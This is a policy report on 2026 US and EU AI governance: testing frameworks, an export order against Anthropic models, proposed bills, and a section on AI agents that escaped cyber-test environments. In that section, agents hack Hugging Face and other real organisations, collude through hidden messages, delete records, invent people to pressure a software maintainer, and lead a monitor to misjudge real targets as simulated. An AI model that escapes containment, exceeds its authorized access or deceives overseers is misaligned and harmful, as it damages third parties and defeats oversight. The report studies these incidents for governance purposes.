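The developer can decline at every step. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The threshold depends only on cyber skills, so a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. Biden's order had also covered biological weapons and loss of human control.

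The White House never published the May draft, so comparisons rely on people who saw it. According to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, the draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, while some in the industry wanted 14 days. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought the two versions were otherwise practically the same. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* describes a larger disagreement, in which some people involved wanted mandatory testing and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, secured the shorter window and the voluntary framework. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, an economic official, also pushed for the clause against licensing.

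A single evaluation can take METR half of a 30-day window or more, so a tester who found a serious problem would have little time to check whether the developer had fixed it. Ninety days would allow a second round of testing, but a developer that waited that long would risk falling behind rivals that had not. If AI time horizons double every seven months, they grow by about a third in 90 days, compared with a tenth in 30. Since the program was voluntary, a developer facing a 90-day wait might have stayed out.

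Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, broadly welcomed the order but told O'Brien that it gave the NSA director too much discretion. He feared that the government could use the policy against companies it was in a dispute with, such as Anthropic.

### The order to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government's next dispute with Anthropic began on June 12, when the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order included foreign nationals inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which the nonprofit filed when it later sued for government records. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Some approved organizations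 regained access to Mythos 5 before the department lifted all the controls on June 30.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, gives both sides' accounts. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had exposed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Neither side published enough evidence for outsiders to tell who was right.

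The clause against licensing did not prevent any of this, because it limits only what its own section authorizes. Commerce used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it notify a company by private letter that it needs a license for certain exports. It had often used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticized the administration for bypassing its own order to use "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had".

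Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the act goes that far. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it, but only if the company "releases" it. Fable's users send questions and get answers without seeing the weights or source code. Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release.

The department's rules on exports inside the country exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled person can work backward from it to the source code. This weakens one possible defense of the ban, that users might copy a model's abilities by collecting large numbers of its answers. The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied the ban to foreigners of every nationality.

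Rozenshtein finds a legal basis more plausible, at least for the weights. But he notes that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. On balance, the department had a fair claim to control who could receive the weights but a weak one to control who could use the model remotely.

### What a president can do without Congress

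An executive order binds federal agencies, but it can bind private companies only through a power that comes from Congress or the Constitution. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because he had no such power. A general duty to test frontier models, or to hold back a dangerous one, needs a statute, and Congress had not passed one by August 2026. The table shows the main laws that a president might use instead.

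| Law | What it could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | Require a license before foreigners receive a model | Remote use may not be an export |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Restrict dealings with foreign countries or people in a declared emergency | Exempts "informational materials", which may include a model's answers |
| Defense Production Act | Make companies report on their models, as Biden did | A report does not stop a release, and a later president can stop asking |
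| Government purchasing law | Make testing a condition of federal contracts | A company can turn down the contract |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Act against false safety claims | A developer can avoid it by making no claims |

None of these laws gives an official clear authority to make a company test a model for biological risk before using it internally. Even voluntary programs can depend on Congress. In July the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws, as the June order had called for. The program relies on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information, and that protection was due to expire on September 30. Protect Democracy quotes a senior official who warned that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

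Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government lacks both a standard process for judging a model and proportionate remedies. A regulator with its own statute could order a company to fix one safeguard or limit one risky function, and the company could appeal. Days before the June letter, Dario Amodei had similarly asked that the government be able to block a model after an outside assessment, with protections against political favoritism.

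Without such a law, officials rely partly on informal pressure. In late June OpenAI agreed, at the government's request, to offer its new models only to partners the government had vetted. No public order required this, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and a company in that position may not feel free to refuse.

### The unpublished testing framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their August 1 deadline. An official confirmed this two days later but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On August 4, White House staff went through it with selected companies, which were not allowed to scan or photograph it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on September 10.

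Most of what is known about the framework comes from unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. One source summed up its definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". During the 30-day review, the models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, so a developer could use a model internally for months before the government saw it. Axios found in September that the final text has no process for companies to report incidents publicly.

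The framework excludes open models and says that nothing in it should restrict them after release. This is an odd choice for an early testing program, because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released. But the exclusion spares small developers and academics a process designed for large companies, and the government could not make foreign developers take part anyway.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, because a developer could train a model to pass a published test and detailed hacking tasks might help attackers. But Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) points out that the June order classifies only the tests. The procedure could be published without revealing them. Companies that were not at the meeting have to decide whether to join a program they haven't read about, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its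 AI rulebook private* that critics fear officials may be choosing who gets a head start.

Outsiders can read the June order and test a model once it is public, but they can't check which companies take part, how officials choose the trusted partners, or whether a model went through the review. They also can't learn what the testers found or whether the developer fixed it. A company could truthfully say that the government had tested its model, and customers wouldn't know whether the result was good.

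Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework on September 1. Two weeks later the government released 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In early November it declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. That month PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's testing center, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were answering informally to a White House office. This arrangement raised concerns about the center's independence.

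## Summer 2026: AI models hack outside organisations, and what the law required

On July 21, 2026, seven weeks after President Trump signed his order on voluntary testing, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) soon reported attacks by models they had been testing. Nobody had told the models to attack outside organisations. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, and it is still unclear whether the AI Act did.

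### OpenAI and Hugging Face

On July 16 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems and that its staff had stopped the intrusion. Five days later OpenAI (2026) said its own models were responsible. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, did most of the hacking.

OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack by setting them problems in an environment that was supposed to be sealed, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The agents got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and broke in to get them. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories between July 11 and 13. They also got into four accounts at other services. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face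 Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face found no unauthorized changes in the software it shipped.

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, eight days after the break-in began, and told Hugging Face the next day. But there had been signs for more than two months. In May, agents in training runs started leaving messages for one another, and by May 26 some had reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw some of this at about that time. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 4 the agents' activity caused an outage, and the next day responders found that agents had taken over an internal system. OpenAI made repairs and restarted its hacking tests on July 7, but agents were back on the internet on July 8.

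The Spokesman-Review's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff failed to notice for weeks that the agents were colluding. According to the chronology in the technical report, some employees did notice parts of the collusion, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand what the messages meant.

### Anthropic's four cases

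OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target of an exercise. It got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records.
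- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library. The software was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model went on to enter more of that company's systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

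The earliest of these attacks took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its search on July 23 and had found all three cases by the next day. It told the victims on July 27 and published its account on July 30. At first it reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found another case, which its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. It disclosed the January case in a longer assessment of all four cases, at least about seven months after the attack. Meta also reported a breakout that summer.

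### The British tests

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to learn what the models could do in the position of a skilled human attacker. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

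In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code anyway. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but conceded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

These actions took place between July 25 and 28. AISI's security team spotted unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped the tests within about an hour of finding the cause. The institute published its findings on August 4.

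### How far misconfiguration explains the attacks

Anthropic at first blamed the test environment. An error had left the machines connected to the internet, though each model had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access. On this account, a model that attacked a real company was simply doing the exercise. Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Irregular, the firm that ran the tests, praised Anthropic's transparency and called for closer industry cooperation, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026).

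The explanation does not fit the other cases. OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, and AISI had opened the connection deliberately. Some mistakes in AISI's instructions led agents to treat the task as impossible within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task.

Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off how powerful the models were. That seems unlikely in OpenAI's case, because Hugging Face had made the attack public before OpenAI worked out that its own models were behind it.

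Anthropic itself withdrew the misconfiguration defense in its later assessment. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the attack and made it clearer that the systems were real. The model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had originally stopped by itself went on attacking in most of the reruns, so its restraint may have been luck. Anthropic now says that the models reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, although it still believes that sealed environments would have prevented all four incidents.

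Both explanations can be true. The models reached real companies through the open connection, and their own faults explain why they carried on despite the signs. A rule that only required developers to seal their test environments would not have been enough, because OpenAI thought it had sealed its own.

### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face hack

SB 53 requires developers to report any "critical safety incident", defined as an event that meets at least one of four descriptions. The table compares the hack with each description. A point is marked as settled if the wording leaves little room for argument. The prototype is assumed to have taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train, which seems likely for one of OpenAI's most capable models.

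| Description in SB 53 | Did the hack meet it? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals model weights, which results in death or bodily injury | No, because the hack injured nobody | Settled |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk: over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | No, because no known loss comes close | Settled |
| Loss of control that causes death or bodily injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but the hack injured nobody | Settled |
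| A model deceives its developer to undermine controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Possibly, though the state found that the hack fell below the reporting threshold | Disputed |

Most people would say that OpenAI lost control of its agents. But a developer has to report a loss of control only if it kills or physically injures someone, and computer break-ins rarely do. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows that legislators chose this limit when they amended the bill so that certain kinds of incident counted only if they resulted in harm.

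Only the deception clause leaves real room for argument. The agents got around OpenAI's network controls and exchanged messages without its leaders realizing, but that is not obviously the same as deceiving the company. The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI was testing whether the models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. The remaining question is whether the hack showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident", and agents that can do this to one company might do far more damage to another. The state's answer, which Pho reports, is defensible but not the only possible one, and only the attorney general could ask a court for a different one.

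Under these definitions, it did not matter that the prototype was unreleased. OpenAI would have had to report the same hack if it had killed someone. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) notes that large developers must also explain in their frameworks how they review the risks before any extensive internal use of a model. Whether a series of tests counts as extensive use is disputed, and the risk summaries that might show how OpenAI treated the prototype are confidential.

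### What the AI Act required

It is disputed whether the break-in was a serious incident under the Act. A leak of personal data could count as a breach of fundamental-rights law, and the Act sets no minimum loss. But OpenAI reported that the agents obtained only limited internal data, so a regulator might find that the harm was not serious enough. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, also sets a deadline for reporting serious security breaches, but it is unclear whether this covers a break-in by a developer's model at another company.

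**Did the Act cover an unreleased model?** This is also disputed, and the answer may differ between the two models. OpenAI never intended to put the prototype on the market, so it has a good argument that the prototype was exempt. But OpenAI described only the prototype as "pre-release". If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI had to manage that model's systemic risks and report any serious incidents the model caused. OpenAI could reply that the prototype did most of the hacking.

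Anthropic would find it harder to use this defense. Three of the four models in its cases were versions of models it released, so its duty to manage their risks began before release.

**What could the AI Office do?** When OpenAI published its first account, the AI Office could only ask questions and rely on the company's goodwill. Its enforcement powers began twelve days later, on August 2. It is less clear whether the Commission can fine a company for a breach that ended before then. The Commission would have an easier case against a failure to report that continued after that date.

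On October 14, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the hacks had raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape a test. The Commission's view on that question will probably matter more than any fine. If it decides the Act does not apply, a developer could run a dangerous model internally for years without having to report anything to the AI Office.

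### Whose intent counts

American computer-crime law requires that a person intended the unauthorized access. Hugging Face had not authorized any access, but the employees who designed the test wanted agents to attack the targets inside it, not Hugging Face.

It is harder to judge what OpenAI knew when it restarted the tests on July 7. Employees had already seen agents reach the internet and take over an internal system. But OpenAI had just blocked the route it knew about, and by its own account the responsible leaders had not understood the warning signs. A prosecutor would struggle to find one person who expected the attack. How much knowledge the law requires is disputed, but a conviction on these facts looks very unlikely.

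Anthropic's staff had even less reason to expect a break-in, since they thought the machines were offline. AISI's staff knew their agents were online, but had given them internet access so they could download tools. Britain's offense requires an intruder to know that the access is unauthorized, so it would not fit AISI's staff either.

Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for negligence instead. The alert in June and the outage in July would be good evidence that OpenAI should have foreseen another escape. But a lawsuit seems unlikely. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), though he added that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". If the victims don't sue, the courts won't get to rule on how careful a developer must be when it tests a model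 like this.

### Duties that begin at release

All the attacks happened during tests, and the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face would never have been released to customers. Yet many duties on developers, such as SB 53's transparency reports, begin only at release.

A model that attacks people on its own initiative may be more dangerous before release than after. To find out what a model can do, a developer removes the safeguards, gives it a hard problem that rewards persistence, and runs the test hundreds or thousands of times. The public gets a version with filters and monitoring. OpenAI says the guardrails in its products would have flagged the Hugging Face hack as unsafe, and Anthropic says its safeguards would have blocked the attacks it disclosed in July. It makes sense for a law to begin at release, when millions of people gain the ability to misuse a model, but such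 a law does not cover the earlier tests, when the model is less guarded.

Outside testers widen the gap because SB 53's duties fall on companies that train frontier models, not on firms that only test them. Irregular built the tests in all four of Anthropic's cases, and AISI is a government body. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that its work on monitoring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It has since asked everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of security practices, and for now these voluntary commitments take the place of regulation.

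A law on internal use could also discourage safety testing, which is a form of internal use. A developer that had to report every strange result might test less, or avoid the tests most likely to reveal a problem. The law should require developers to contain dangerous tests properly, but not penalize them for running such tests.

### Proposals to change SB 53

Scott Wiener said that Newsom should have accepted his original bill, SB 1047. Its reporting rule would probably have worked better, because it covered models that acted without a user's request even if nobody was hurt. But the rule applied only to incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, and the state might have found that OpenAI's hack did not. SB 1047 would not have prohibited the test, because its ban on using a dangerous model exempted evaluations. The bill's annual audits might have found the weak monitoring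 if an auditor had come at the right time.

On August 21 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI was the first major developer to request changes. It wants developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. It would define a serious incident as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

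This definition fits the Hugging Face hack very well, but other incidents less well. It would leave out a model that shut down a hospital's computers without reading any files. It would also leave out the theft of OpenAI's own weights, and perhaps AISI's worst case, in which the agent tried to fool a person instead of breaking through a security control. But the word "could" is useful because it would let the law cover an escape before the victim had lost anything.

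Newsom responded on September 18 by ordering state agencies to draft new safety rules, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order asks experts to consider independent audits and a "kill switch" to shut down a dangerous model, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026), but it does not yet require a kill switch. By November he was recommending one himself, according to LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

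None of these steps changes what developers have to report. California must finish reviewing the definitions that determine which companies and models SB 53 covers by January, but that review doesn't include the definition of an incident, so legislators may have to address it separately. Singer and colleagues argue that the state must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

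A reportable incident will be hard to define in law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points to a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after it passed, there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report. A definition can also be too broad, giving a state office more reports than it can use. When Anthropic searched its 481 million records for signs of internet access, the first stage flagged 9.2 million for a closer look, but the whole search produced only the four incidents the company already knew about.

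A simpler trigger would be a model's unauthorized access to someone else's computer system, whatever the loss. A company can usually establish that within days, without estimating the risk of a catastrophe. This trigger would cover OpenAI's hack and all four of Anthropic's cases. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, three of the four triggers in the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, also require no harm, and developers would have 72 hours to report.

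### Would earlier notice have prevented the harm?

A reporting deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, and OpenAI's staff made several discoveries. The table shows when a report on each would have been due under a broader definition of an incident, using SB 53's 15-day deadline and the 72-hour deadline that New York will impose from 2027. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI told the public on July 21.

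| What OpenAI discovered | Due after 15 days | Due after 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26: a team saw agents reach the internet | June 10 | May 29 |
| June 27: a security tool raised an alert | July 12 | June 30 |
| July 5: responders found that agents had taken over a system | July 20 | July 8 |
| July 19: staff noticed the activity that led them to Hugging Face | August 3 | July 22 |

If the reporting period had started on July 19, a better definition would not have helped Hugging Face, because even the 72-hour deadline fell after OpenAI's public statement. A report in May or June could have been more useful, because someone outside the company might have asked why agents kept getting online. That would have required the law to cover near misses and OpenAI's employees to recognize one. The staff on call in June did not think the problem was serious enough to stop the test, and SB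 53 gives the state no power to stop one.

Early notice may help other developers more than the first victim. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement and found attacks that had gone unnoticed for months. If OpenAI had made its announcement in May, Anthropic might have found the open connection in its own tests two months sooner.

AISI's agents began to target real people on July 25, four days after OpenAI's announcement, because the institute had not yet reconsidered its practice of giving agents open internet access. By July 24 Anthropic had found that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems, but it did not publish the finding until July 30. A legal duty to warn every tester of a model within a day would have ensured that AISI knew about the danger while it was still testing Mythos 5.

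So a better definition would mostly have sped up notice. To prevent the break-in itself, the law would have needed to set rules for the test. It could require developers to try to break out of their own test environments before using them, and to halt all similar tests after an escape until they understand the cause. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over one of its systems, and a rule of that kind might well have prevented the restart. Live monitoring would also help, but it can fail. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated.

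## Autumn 2026: a voluntary accord and three bills in Congress

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed a two-page AI safety accord that no court can enforce. By early December, members of Congress had written three bills that would do much more, including one that could limit how fast AI improves, but Congress had passed none of them.

### The accord and its deadlines

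The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- Internal controls should monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should keep their models from hacking into other systems.
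- An internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls.
- An independent committee of the board should hear from all of these people and make sure the company acts on their findings.

The controls apply during training, earlier than most American rules do, and the passage on hacking is relevant to the summer's break-ins. But the accord creates no legal duty and carries no penalty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Amazon and Microsoft, which joined the White House commitments of 2023, are not among the six.

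On the same day, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the White House task force that deals with the companies is called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that it adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027. The task force has asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, the control of models, and who is accountable for them.

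On December 3, the task force and the companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The schedule sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. They may also start work a month before the standards exist, and each company writes its own standards.

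### When voluntary review works as approval

Trump's June order on testing said that it did not authorize a licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, argues that the administration's steps since April nevertheless amount to "a de facto licensing regime". The clearest evidence is from June, when a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to shut down two models and OpenAI then agreed to let the government vet who could use its new models.

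*Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Sam Liccardo, 2026) announced a letter in which two Democrats and two Republicans asked the department to explain its legal authority, its technical evaluations and its review process. Licensing laws normally specify who needs a license, what applicants have to show and how they can appeal, but the federal review of AI models gives developers none of this.

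A developer can still legally release a model without review, but since June it can't be sure that officials won't intervene. Review therefore works as approval whenever officials worry about a particular model. So far they have worried mainly about hacking. Nothing would stop the release of a model with a danger that officials overlooked or that its developer never showed them.

Officials made another request over cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and military messages secret. Anthropic and OpenAI had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In early December The New York Times reported, in a story that Digg summarized, that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said they had restricted access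 to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

The companies guarded the results, which they had good reasons to do anyway, but did not publicly agree to stop looking for more. Outsiders can't tell whether that was the right outcome. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it may want to keep some weaknesses secret for reasons other than public safety. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing the research, since nobody can assume such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. Under a statute, the NSA would have had to justify its request to someone, and the companies would have known whether they could refuse.

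### The House bills and the price of preemption

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. In exchange, it would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office described the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", because state attorneys general could have enforced the federal version.

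Few people accepted the exchange. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI rules, called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but worse than nothing as long as it overrode so many state laws.

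Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, which narrowed preemption to the subjects it covered: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reports. States could still have protected children and regulated companies that use AI. The change addressed the complaint that Congress was blocking state rules without replacing them, although states could not have adopted stricter rules on the subjects the bill covered.

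The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, which are those that had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. Counting spending is an improvement on SB 53, but the revenue test would still exempt a well-funded laboratory with almost no sales. The official in charge could raise the thresholds but not lower them, and so could not extend the law to a smaller model that turned out to be dangerous.

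A large developer would publish a framework that meets federal minimum requirements and hire an auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. "Very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed independent verification organization. It would judge whether the company's precautions are good enough, which the annual audit would not assess.

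"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion of benefits a year and carry a 1% yearly chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion a year, less than the benefits, so the model is good enough. But the developer and its customers would get most of the benefits, while people who never used the model would bear much of the harm from a disaster. Many people would also reject a 1% yearly chance of such a disaster almost regardless of the benefits, so it would be sensible to add a separate ceiling on the risk.

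A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the commerce secretary. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use, provisionally for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. Disobeying would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. The developer could challenge the order at a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify it, and then in court. Federal officials could not restrict a frontier model on these grounds in any other way, which would probably rule out another improvised order like the one in June.

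Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking. That change may therefore have won over safety groups but lost Republican support.

### The Senate draft, MONITOR and SAFE

In the Senate, the Republican leader John Thune, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were working on a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a September Reuters report on its terms. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override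 state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests and had not published a text.

Two stronger proposals appeared in the first week of December. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. The table compares both with FRONTIER. Its entries for MONITOR and SAFE are based on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), and a dash marks a point which that comparison leaves open. FRONTIER's terms come from the July bill except where the table mentions the revision.

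| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Private verifiers that the government licenses | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Internal use | Covered by risk reports and emergency orders | — | Tests before internal deployment |
| Power to block a model | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, by withholding approval | Yes, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous |
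| Licensing of models | No | Yes, before release | No general license, but models must meet government standards |
| Liability | Civil penalties; no new right for victims to sue | — | Developers liable for unintended actions against third parties |
| Limits on the pace of development | None directly | None directly | Regulator can limit growth in capabilities or in the resources used |
| State law | Revision leaves stronger laws in place | Leaves stronger laws in place | Leaves stronger laws in place |
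| Start date | One year for frameworks and audits | — | Emergency orders almost at once; most duties after 18 months |

SAFE would close two gaps that the Hugging Face break-in exposed. Government evaluators would see a model before its developer used it internally, so the review would cover models never meant for release, such as OpenAI's hacking prototype. Hugging Face would also have had a clearer claim for its losses, because SAFE would make developers liable for what their models do to outsiders, even if nobody intended it.

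No earlier federal bill included limits on pace. The regulator could make a company "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The regulator would first have to decide how to measure growth, which developers themselves dispute. In late November OpenAI suggested measuring it by how well a model predicts text, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied that this misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

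### The best case for each approach

The administration can defend cooperation as faster than legislation. The companies have 93 days from signing the accord to hire an auditor, while FRONTIER allows a year and SAFE allows 18 months for most duties, and Congress would have to pass either bill first. Engineers may also speak more openly to officials who can't fine their employer, and both sides can rewrite an accord as soon as it goes out of date. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican who disagreed with Trump's description of the AI threat as a "hoax", wanted the industry to work out its own rules before Congress put some of them into law.

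These advantages hold as long as the companies are willing to cooperate. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, told Senate leaders in September that voluntary transparency goes only as far as the companies allow. They asked for binding government standards and for independent tests before both internal and external use. According to the accord's text, its measures might eventually belong in law, so legislation could follow voluntary cooperation.

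FRONTIER's supporters offer an answer to the pacing problem. The Foundation for American Innovation praises the bill for leaving detailed technical standards out of the statute and drawing on private expertise. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, wants a "competitive market of independent verifiers", according to reactions reproduced by Capitol Releases. Unlike most technology laws, the bill requires verifiers to explain how their methods will keep up with new models before they can get a license, and they can lose the license if those methods become obsolete.

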